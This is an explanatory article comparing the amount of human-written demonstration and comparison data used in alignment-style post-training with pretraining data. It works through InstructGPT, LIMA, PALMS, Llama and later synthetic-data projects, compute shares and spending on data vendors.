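# How much human data alignment-style training needs, compared with pretraining

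## Pretraining, demonstrations and comparisons

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, go through two broad phases of training. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words from the web, books and computer code. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. Alignment-style training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, be helpful and decline harmful requests. Much of its data consists of text or judgements that people produce for the purpose, which is slow and expensive. How much of this data a developer needs is an open question. Published training sets range from a thousand examples to hundreds of millions.

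Alignment-style training is narrower than what "alignment" often means in AI safety, where it can refer to making sure that a system's aims are safe, including in situations nobody rehearsed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. They made no claim about "human values" at large. Evidence that a little data makes a model polite and obedient therefore doesn't show that the same is enough to make its aims safe.

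### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are usually split into more. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "so long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

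The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and train them further. Its developer, Meta, pretrained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on post-training gives the usual range as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Nobody has to label pretraining text, because the right answer is always the next token in the document. In learning to predict it, the model picks up grammar, facts, some arithmetic and many prejudices.

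A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, so it simply continues text. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt (the text a user supplies) "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and John McCain, and later to an executive order, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training the same base model, answered in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

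Both outputs contain the right name, so in this case the model already had the fact before post-training. Post-training changed its output so that it states the fact, adds a little and stops. One question about a famous president isn't evidence about harder tasks. A user can even get answers from a base model with no further training. Jurafsky and Martin explain that if the prompt is a question followed by "A:", an answer becomes the most likely continuation, because the pretraining text contains many lists of questions and answers.

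The phases also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and "midtraining", a late phase of training on selected text. If some of that text looks like instructions and answers, the model learns a little of what post-training would teach it, but totals of post-training data don't include that text.

Post-training has grown, and Lambert divides it into imitation of example responses, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. This last kind is meant to improve skill more than manners and relies little on human judgement, so the question of how much human data is needed mainly concerns demonstrations and comparisons.

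### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the model should imitate. It counts as a human demonstration only if a person wrote the response. Behaviour cloning means learning to act by imitating recorded examples of the desired behaviour, as when a program learns to steer from recordings of human drivers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning for language models. According to *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), a model's responses after SFT should closely resemble those in the training data.

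Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated response, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. The loss on one demonstration, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

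A token adds nothing to the loss if the model already gives it probability 1. With the probabilities quoted above and natural logarithms, a demonstration that continued with "all" would add 0.82 at that position, and one that continued with "that" would add 2.53. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to make the demonstrated tokens more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the pretraining objective on different text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) states that supervised fine-tuning "is no different from pre-training". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, likewise treat the demonstrations as simply more training data. One technical difference is that developers often mask out the prompt, as in *Aegis* (2025), so that the loss covers only the response.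 Apart from that, a demonstration is a short document with a particular layout. It is therefore rather surprising that a few thousand more documents should visibly change a model that has already trained on trillions of tokens.

The loss also limits what a demonstration can convey. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) rewrites the loss as the cross-entropy (roughly, the distance) between the model's probabilities and a target that puts 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other. That target gives no credit for an equally good answer in different words and doesn't distinguish a harmless alternative from a terrible one.

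### Comparisons

A comparison is a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt is "What is malaria?", and a response that quotes a public health page is preferred to one that claims not to know. Comparisons are appealing in large part because people can often recognise a good poem or explanation that they could not have written.

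A reward model is a model that learns from comparisons to score responses. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs a single number $r_\phi(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ (here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters). If $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost, the standard assumption is that the probability of this verdict depends only on the gap between the two scores:

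$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's score is 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability or the loss, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

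Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in place of human judges. The model being trained, which has normally already gone through SFT, generates responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues needed no further human labels for this step because they had already trained the reward model on human judgements.

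Lambert writes that SFT updates a model token by token, while RLHF updates it on the response as a whole. RLHF also gives the model information about what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks. But RLHF is more complicated, and its reward only approximates what people want. It also usually needs a model that can already follow instructions, so developers tend to pay for comparisons on top of demonstrations.

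### Counting the data

People measure training data in examples, tokens, computation, labour hours or money. These measures are not proportional to one another, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment with a small number of demonstrations, used a training set of 1,000 examples. The set contains about 750,000 tokens, the length of several novels. Responses from the how-to site wikiHow average 1,811 tokens, while those from a collection of language tasks average 92. The whole set amounts to one token for every 20 million of the 15 trillion used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, a later and larger model than the one *LIMA* started from.

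The computation used in training depends on the model's size and the number of tokens it processes. Models usually train on small datasets several times. Zhou and colleagues made 15 passes through theirs, processing roughly 11 million tokens, which is still less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. But computation is a poor guide to human effort, because in RLHF a developer can keep generating and scoring responses for as long as the budget lasts without collecting more human data.

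Comparisons are also hard to count. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a single ranking can count as one item or as many as 36. The pairs from one ranking are also not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

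A dataset that is one part in 20 million by tokens can be nearly all of the writing that a developer pays for. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful response takes an hour to write and check, and that the work costs $50 an hour. A thousand responses would then take one person about half a year of full-time work and cost $50,000. Pretraining text took vastly more human time to write, but people wrote it for their own reasons, and the developer commissioned hardly any of it.

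Even then, the number of examples does not determine the hours of work. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of their responses themselves and took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, so for most of the set the work was choosing examples. The hours do not determine the cost either, because the work may be unpaid. Jurafsky and Martin report that 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages volunteered to write 204,000 pairs of instructions and responses for the multilingual Aya project. Those pairs are about 0.04 per cent of the 503 million instructions that their textbook credits to Aya as a whole, so the total barely reflects the volunteers' work.

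The gap between 204,000 and 503 million is a reason to be careful with large totals in general. Developers can convert older datasets into instructions automatically by putting their questions and labels into templates, or they can have a model write the examples. Synthetic data is training examples or judgements that a model produced, and distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Both can increase the number of examples with almost no human labour, though people may still have written the prompts, checked the results or supplied the data that trained the stronger model.

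### Used, sufficient and minimal amounts

The amount of training data a developer reports using reflects its budget, deadline and quality standard, and some of that data may have been unnecessary. An experiment can show that a certain amount was enough for a particular base model to pass a particular test, given the examples and training procedure used. Nobody directly observes the smallest amount that would have been enough.

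It is easier to show that a given number of examples is enough than to show that fewer would not be. For a fixed base model, training procedure and test, one success with $N$ examples shows that the minimum is at most $N$. One failure with $N$ examples does not establish that the minimum is higher, because a better choice of $N$ examples might have succeeded. The 1,000 examples in LIMA are therefore only an upper bound on the minimum for the results that Zhou and colleagues report. A stronger base model or a more lenient test lowers the minimum, while requiring reliable refusals or long conversations may raise it.

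How much data is enough also depends on the intended result. Jurafsky and Martin describe work by Bianchi and colleagues in which 500 safety examples, added to a large set of ordinary instructions, were enough to reduce a model's harmfulness substantially. A model wrote the safe responses and people reviewed them. Because a substantial reduction in harmfulness is not the same as reliable safety, this result doesn't establish how much human data a safe assistant needs.

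Much of the evidence bears on what Zhou and colleagues called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and alignment training only selects the format and style in which the model uses them. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment training. The hypothesis does not follow as readily from a small set's apparent success, because the test may have mainly measured format and style. In that case, we would learn little from the result about the other things people want from an assistant.

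## How much human data developers have reported using

Developers rarely publish full figures for the human data behind their models. InstructGPT is an exception, because Ouyang and colleagues reported the size of each dataset and how much computation the main training runs used. They started from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, and chose those who did well on a screening test.

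### InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings

InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning set contained 12,725 prompts, each with a demonstration. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and the other 1,430 came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. OpenAI needed the contractors' prompts to train the first version because customers didn't often send plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

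The figure of 12,725 overstates how many separate things people wrote. For some tasks, a contractor wrote one instruction and several worked examples. For example, a contractor might write an instruction to judge the mood of a tweet and supply five tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". The researchers could turn this one piece of work into five demonstrations, each a single word long, by asking for the label of one tweet and giving the other four labeled tweets in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many examples they built this way, but the lengths suggest that there were many. The contractors' prompts average 437 tokens, against 153 for the customers', and half of the responses to the contractors' prompts are 18 tokens or fewer.

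The published averages also allow a rough count in tokens, though what follows is arithmetic and not a figure from the paper. The training and validation sets together hold 12,845 responses to contractors' prompts, with a mean length of 38 tokens, and 1,533 responses to customers' prompts, with a mean of 88:

$$12{,}845 \times 38 + 1{,}533 \times 88 \approx 623{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. Not counting prompts, InstructGPT's demonstrations amount to about one token for every 480,000 tokens of pretraining. With prompts, they total about 6.5 million tokens, or one for every 46,000, but some of that text repeats the same worked examples in different combinations. InstructGPT's training set has nearly 13 times as many examples as LIMA's but less response text.

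Contractors gave more of their attention to rankings. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, four fifths of them from customers, with one ranking for each. At four to nine outputs per ranking, that makes between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. Contractors also ranked outputs for 17,887 validation prompts, more than a third of all the prompts they ranked, and budgets that list only training data leave this work out.

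Two contractors judging the same pair agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another in an earlier project on summaries. Some of the data therefore goes towards averaging out disagreement, and a task on which people agreed more would presumably need less data.

For the final stage, reinforcement learning, the researchers used 31,144 prompts from customers.

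### Less than 2 per cent of the computation

A standard approximation of the computation in a training run, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual pretraining data, applies to a range of open models, is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed. For GPT-3 this gives about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of the largest model and 60 for RLHF. Those are 0.13 per cent and 1.6 per cent of the pretraining figure.

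OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the same models, put the share at "less than 2% of the compute and data relative to model pretraining". That is close for compute, since the two stages add up to 1.8 per cent. The human data was far below 2 per cent, since 2 per cent of the 300 billion pretraining tokens would be 6 billion, nearly ten thousand times the length of all the demonstrations.

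The two shares differ for several reasons. The supervised model went through its training set 16 times. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, which is normally a sign to stop, but the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings kept improving. The 16 passes cover only about 92 million tokens of prompts and responses, while 4.9 petaflop/s-days should be enough for about 400 million. Padding each example to the model's full 2,048-token window would explain the difference. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but if it's right, most of the computation in supervised fine-tuning was used to process padding.

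Reinforcement learning widened the gap further. The model generated 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt. For every response, the researchers also trained it on eight examples from the web pages and books used to pretrain GPT-3. RLHF had made the model worse at several standard language tasks, and adding this text largely prevented that. If each of the roughly 2 million pretraining examples was 2,048 tokens long, they contained 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the pretraining total, and processing them would have taken about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days used for InstructGPT's RLHF. The 1.4 per cent figure may also explain how OpenAI arrived at "less than 2%" for data as well as for computation.

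OpenAI concluded from the small share that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it has so little room to teach new ones. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues named a year later. If the replayed text accounts for most of the 2 per cent, the share of new material was much smaller, and the argument is somewhat stronger. But the argument assumes that what a model can learn from a dataset is roughly proportional to the dataset's size, and the InstructGPT figures are not evidence for that.

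### What the labelers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt did better, the model trained only on demonstrations did better again, and the models also trained with RLHF did best. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of direct comparisons and to the prompted version in 71 per cent.

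For the prompted version, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put in front of the user's instruction, and they kept the text that the reward model scored highest. Those two hours of work produced a large part of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and the contractors' demonstrations and rankings account for the rest.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that pretraining a GPT-3 model of the smaller size took 27.5 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for the largest. So on this test, adding human data improved results more than increasing pretraining computation about 130-fold. The test measured which answers to customers' requests labelers preferred, not general ability. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter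 InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a plain GPT-3 of the same size.

Labelers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way as those who had. This suggests that the training labelers were not simply favoring what they and their colleagues had taught the model to do, although both groups came from the same suppliers.

The researchers also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of older language-processing datasets that other groups had rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the FLAN model's in 78 per cent of cases and to the T0 model's in 79 per cent. Both models also scored below the one trained on OpenAI's 12,725 demonstrations alone. The reward model's scores for the FLAN model stopped rising after 400,000 training examples.

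Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. Classification and question answering dominate the older datasets because they are easy to mark automatically, but they made up only about 18 per cent of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Thirteen thousand examples of relevant tasks helped these customers more than a million examples of less relevant ones. The two kinds of data differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that relevance alone made the difference, but it does rule out the number of examples as the main factor.

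### Published budgets from 2020 to 2025

InstructGPT's method came from an earlier OpenAI project on a single task, summarising Reddit posts, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers did not have to pay for demonstrations, because Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary of it. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries and set about 5 per cent of them aside. They paid for 64,832 comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with these comparisons to the users' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the users, the figure was 43 per cent.

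The researchers usually collected one judgement per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. The reward model got worse when they left out the judgements that labelers had been less sure of, and leaving out the labelers who disagreed most with the researchers did not help either. For comparisons, then, more data with some noise worked better than less data with the noise removed. Small, carefully chosen sets of demonstrations such as LIMA are based on the opposite assumption, that less data of higher quality works better.

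Anthropic tried fine-tuning without human demonstrations in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose the more helpful of two replies at every turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness (44,000 + 52,000 + 22,000) and 44,000 for harmlessness (42,000 + 2,000), or 162,000 in all by my addition.

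The total counts only comparisons, so it leaves out the user messages in these conversations, all of which workers wrote. It also overstates the human input in one respect, because a typical conversation supplied about four comparisons, so there were only about 40,000 conversations.

The last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from a five-week period in which Anthropic retrained the model roughly every week and gave workers the new version. Anthropic did this because a reward model learns from replies people have already seen. As the assistant improves, its replies become less like those in the old comparisons, and the reward model becomes less reliable at telling good replies from very good ones. This helps explain why developers kept buying comparisons, which go out of date in a way that well-written demonstrations do not.

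*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 27,540 human demonstrations and 1,418,091 human comparisons, about 51 comparisons for each demonstration. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations because it judged that tens of thousands were enough, and because the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as those the annotators wrote. These reasons don't show whether a tenth as many demonstrations would have been enough.

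Later reports describe many more examples and much less human writing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes several rounds of human comparisons, without giving a total, and more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for programming alone. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports about 20,000 human-annotated items and a synthetic share of over 98 per cent. For *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues assembled about 939,000 demonstrations from public and synthetic sources and had a model judge the comparisons. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by earlier DeepSeek models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) and the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) also relied mainly on other models' outputs.

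The table counts only training data, not responses that a model generates and discards during reinforcement learning. It includes *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, as another early example.

| Project | Human demonstrations | Human comparisons | Synthetic examples | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | about 117,000, by Reddit users | 64,832 | none | 200–300 billion |
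| *WebGPT*, 2021 | about 6,000 | 19,578 released | none | 300 billion |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings | none | 300 billion |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, 2022 | none for fine-tuning | about 162,000 | no count | hundreds of billions |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | no total disclosed | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3, 2024 | undisclosed | undisclosed | over 2.7 million for programming | over 15 trillion |
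| Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | over 98% of the data | 9 trillion |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | over 100,000, from existing sets | none new | most of the rest of 939,000 | over 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | most of about 800,000 | 14.8 trillion |
| SmolLM3, 2025 | no separate count | none new | most of 1.8 billion tokens | 11 trillion |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | no separate count | none new | most of about 2 million | about 6 trillion |

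### Why the human-written share fell

Pretraining data grew about fiftyfold between GPT-3 and Llama 3, and *UberWeb* lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, 120 times GPT-3's total. The number of human demonstrations did not keep pace. Most of the numbers developers disclose are between about ten thousand and a little over a hundred thousand, and the larger ones come from text that people had already written for other purposes. If the need for human demonstrations rose in proportion to pretraining data, InstructGPT's 12,725 would correspond to more than 600,000 for a model of Llama 3's generation, and no developer in the table reports a number close to that.

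Fine-tuning data as a whole did grow, from InstructGPT's 6.5 million tokens to SmolLM3's 1.8 billion, a nearly 300-fold increase, counting prompts in both cases. Relative to pretraining data, it rose from about 0.002 per cent to about 0.016 per cent. Models wrote most of the additional fine-tuning text.

Developers turned to model-written answers partly because, once an assistant can write an acceptable answer, producing another hundred thousand takes only computation and some filtering, while a hundred thousand human answers take years of work. Assistants also became good enough that training them to imitate ordinary annotators had little appeal, as Meta found with Llama 2. And developers began fine-tuning on long mathematical solutions and computer programs, which take an expert a long time to write and which software can often check.

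The fall is partly an effect of how people count, though, because totals of synthetic data leave out the human data used to train the model that produced it. Tülu 3's comparisons are synthetic because OpenAI's GPT-4o judged them, so the table would count zero human comparisons, although GPT-4o's judgements may depend on a very large number. OpenAI has not disclosed how many human demonstrations and comparisons it used for GPT-4o. Anthropic's count of 162,000 comparisons similarly leaves out other comparison data that the reward models trained on before they saw any of the crowdworkers' choices.

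Complete accounts also come mostly from open projects, which have small annotation budgets and good reason to reuse public data. The companies with the largest budgets for human data publish the least about it. A reader relying only on the table would therefore probably overestimate how far human work has declined across the industry.

Meanwhile, reinforcement learning took a larger share of the computation. DeepSeek reported using about 2.66 million GPU-hours to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, and about 5,000, or 0.2 per cent as many, for V3's original post-training. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, the company reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and its experimental predecessor, or 5.5 per cent of the figure for V3's pretraining. xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, also in 2025, as running at pretraining scale.

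This extra computation needs little more human writing, because the model can attempt the same problem thousands of times while a program grades each attempt. But someone still has to supply useful problems and a reliable way to grade them, and much of the laboratories' recent spending on people goes towards this.

### Spending on experts and task environments

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to train and test models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese account of a report by The Information. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the contractors.

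These figures imply that model companies paid this one supplier about $560 million in six months, and that contractors received about $410 million. Assuming, for illustration, that contractors earned an average of $100 an hour, their pay would cover about 4 million hours, or 4,000 people working full time for half a year. By comparison, InstructGPT had about 40 contractors. Some of the money pays for evaluating models rather than training them, and the reported figures don't separate the two.

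Estimates for the whole market are rougher. Gold (2026), in the CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, quotes an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook who considers the industry worth at least $17 billion. "Worth" could refer to yearly sales or to the value of the companies, which would imply very different amounts of human data. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (November 2026).

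The work people do to produce this data has also changed. Gold describes Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now asks models questions that a patient or physician might ask. She looks for misleading, alarmist or unsafe answers and writes better ones. Mercor's experts mark responses against a rubric, a list of criteria they write with others in their field. A rubric takes skill and time to write, but a developer can then use it to mark many responses. Rubrics don't fit well under either demonstrations or comparisons, so a count of only those two would miss them.

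Hourly rates reflect the skill involved. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for this kind of work in October 2026. At that rate, a thousand responses that took an hour each would cost $400,000. An advertised rate is probably near the top of the range, and Mercor's contractors as a group may earn much less.

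Laboratories also buy task environments, simulated settings such as a copy of an office program, where a model attempts a job and software checks the result. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The amount actually spent may have been quite different. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks, which would make the purchase a hedge against a decline in Mercor's main business. There is no separate figure for environments in the $500 million that Chinese laboratories reportedly spend.

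硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data industry, cites people in the business who quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of how someone used an application, and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a complete recording of a task at work. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, and the article describes single orders of that size as routine.

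These sums are compatible with the small numbers of demonstrations in the table. A laboratory can spend more on people every year while people write a falling share of its training examples, because each piece of human work costs more and the number of synthetic examples grows even faster. Much of the work is also meant to make models better at law, medicine or programming. None of the published totals separates the cost of that work from the cost of teaching a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, so we can't work out from them what alignment-style training costs.

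Laboratories also don't know in advance which purchases they need. A company that expects to earn billions from a model may sensibly buy data that has a modest chance of helping, especially if its competitors are buying it too. According to 硅星人, model companies have recently begun to calculate the return on what they buy and to run ablations, which compare the results of training with and without a given dataset. Some found that the data was poor and blacklisted the supplier, but any account of the laboratories' spending would still include what they paid for it.

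## Experiments that train on about a thousand examples

To find out whether much less data than the published budgets would be enough, someone has to train a model on that little and test it. OpenAI tried this with 80 examples in 2021, the year before InstructGPT. Meta's LIMA used 1,000 in 2023, and two projects in 2025 used about as many to improve mathematical reasoning.

### PALMS: 80 answers for GPT-3

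In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison tried to improve GPT-3's answers on sensitive subjects. They chose eight categories, including abuse, health, political opinion and terrorism, and wrote down a position on each. On health, for example, the model should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatments. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Ten of the questions dealt with weaknesses they had seen in GPT-3's answers, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The other 70 covered history, science, technology and government policy.

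The set came to about 120 kilobytes, against 570 gigabytes of pretraining text, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). That is one part in 4.75 million, or about 0.00002 per cent. (The announcement gives a percentage a hundred times smaller, apparently because someone put a percent sign after the fraction.)

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with two passes through the data. They also trained a control version at each size on 100 excerpts from books and Wikipedia. They then asked every model 40 new questions on the sensitive subjects and sampled three answers to each. Only 6 of the questions resembled one in the training set. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the written position.

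At every size, the models trained on the 80 answers had higher average human ratings than the original GPT-3, and their ratings rose with size. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the average rating went from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.38 to 3.58 on politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Among the largest models, the original also had the worst average score from software that estimates how toxic a reader would find a text, the PALMS model had the best, and the control was in between. Training reduced the PALMS model's general ability only slightly. Its largest loss across 18 tests of arithmetic, trivia and language was about two percentage points.

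The PALMS model had a better average rating, but some of its answers were still bad. In one test question, a child said that a teacher was sexually abusing them and had asked them to keep it secret. The original GPT-3 defended the teacher. The PALMS model called this grooming and suggested telling another adult or the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison published this answer because its rating was close to 3.93, the model's average for questions about abuse.

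The control excerpts were good prose, but they weren't answers to questions, so some of the difference between the two sets of models may come from practice at answering questions rather than from training on values. A control set of 80 bland questions and answers would have separated the two effects.

The choice of 80 examples also rested on fairly superficial measures. Solaiman and Dennison first trained the largest model on increasing numbers of their own questions and answers. Punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples, but they don't report a similar curve for the ratings on sensitive subjects. They also suggest that larger models should need fewer examples for the same change in behaviour. The experiment didn't test this directly, because every size trained on the same 80 examples, but it did show that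 larger models improved more from them.

The small training set came out of a larger project. One of the researchers had written an earlier set of answers, but the model trained on them answered poorly, so the pair hired the professional. The final test alone took 8,640 human ratings by my count (24 models, 120 answers each, three raters), or 108 for every training example. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflicts in GPT-3's outputs, describes the process as requiring a lot of labour, time and money. A developer who needed only the training, not the evidence, could skip most of the ratings but would then have little idea which weaknesses the next ten questions should address.

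### How LIMA's examples compared with commercial assistants

PALMS tried to change a model's answers on eight subjects. Zhou and colleagues had a broader aim with LIMA, to turn a base model into a general assistant. They started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta had pretrained and released to researchers, and used only supervised fine-tuning, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

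Zhou and colleagues wrote their own 200 responses in a uniform style, often acknowledging the question briefly before answering it. Another 400 examples came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. To be included, a Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, have a score of at least 10 from users' votes, be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and avoid the first person. The votes are human judgements of quality, much like the comparisons that other developers pay for, but Zhou and colleagues got them free.

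The test used 300 prompts. Of these, 70 came from Reddit and 230 from team members who had not written the training prompts. Those members had talked a good deal beforehand with the people who had, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some shared assumptions are visible in the data. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better.

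| Rival, as of April 2023 | LIMA equal or preferred | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% | 35% |

The middle column counts ties as well as wins, though people often quote it as a win rate. Two equally good models that tied on a fifth of the prompts would each be "equal or preferred" 60 per cent of the time. So the 58 per cent against Bard doesn't mean that LIMA was better, and Zhou and colleagues say that people typically preferred Bard, Claude and GPT-4 to LIMA. When GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers as judge, it preferred LIMA's response to its own 19 per cent of the time.

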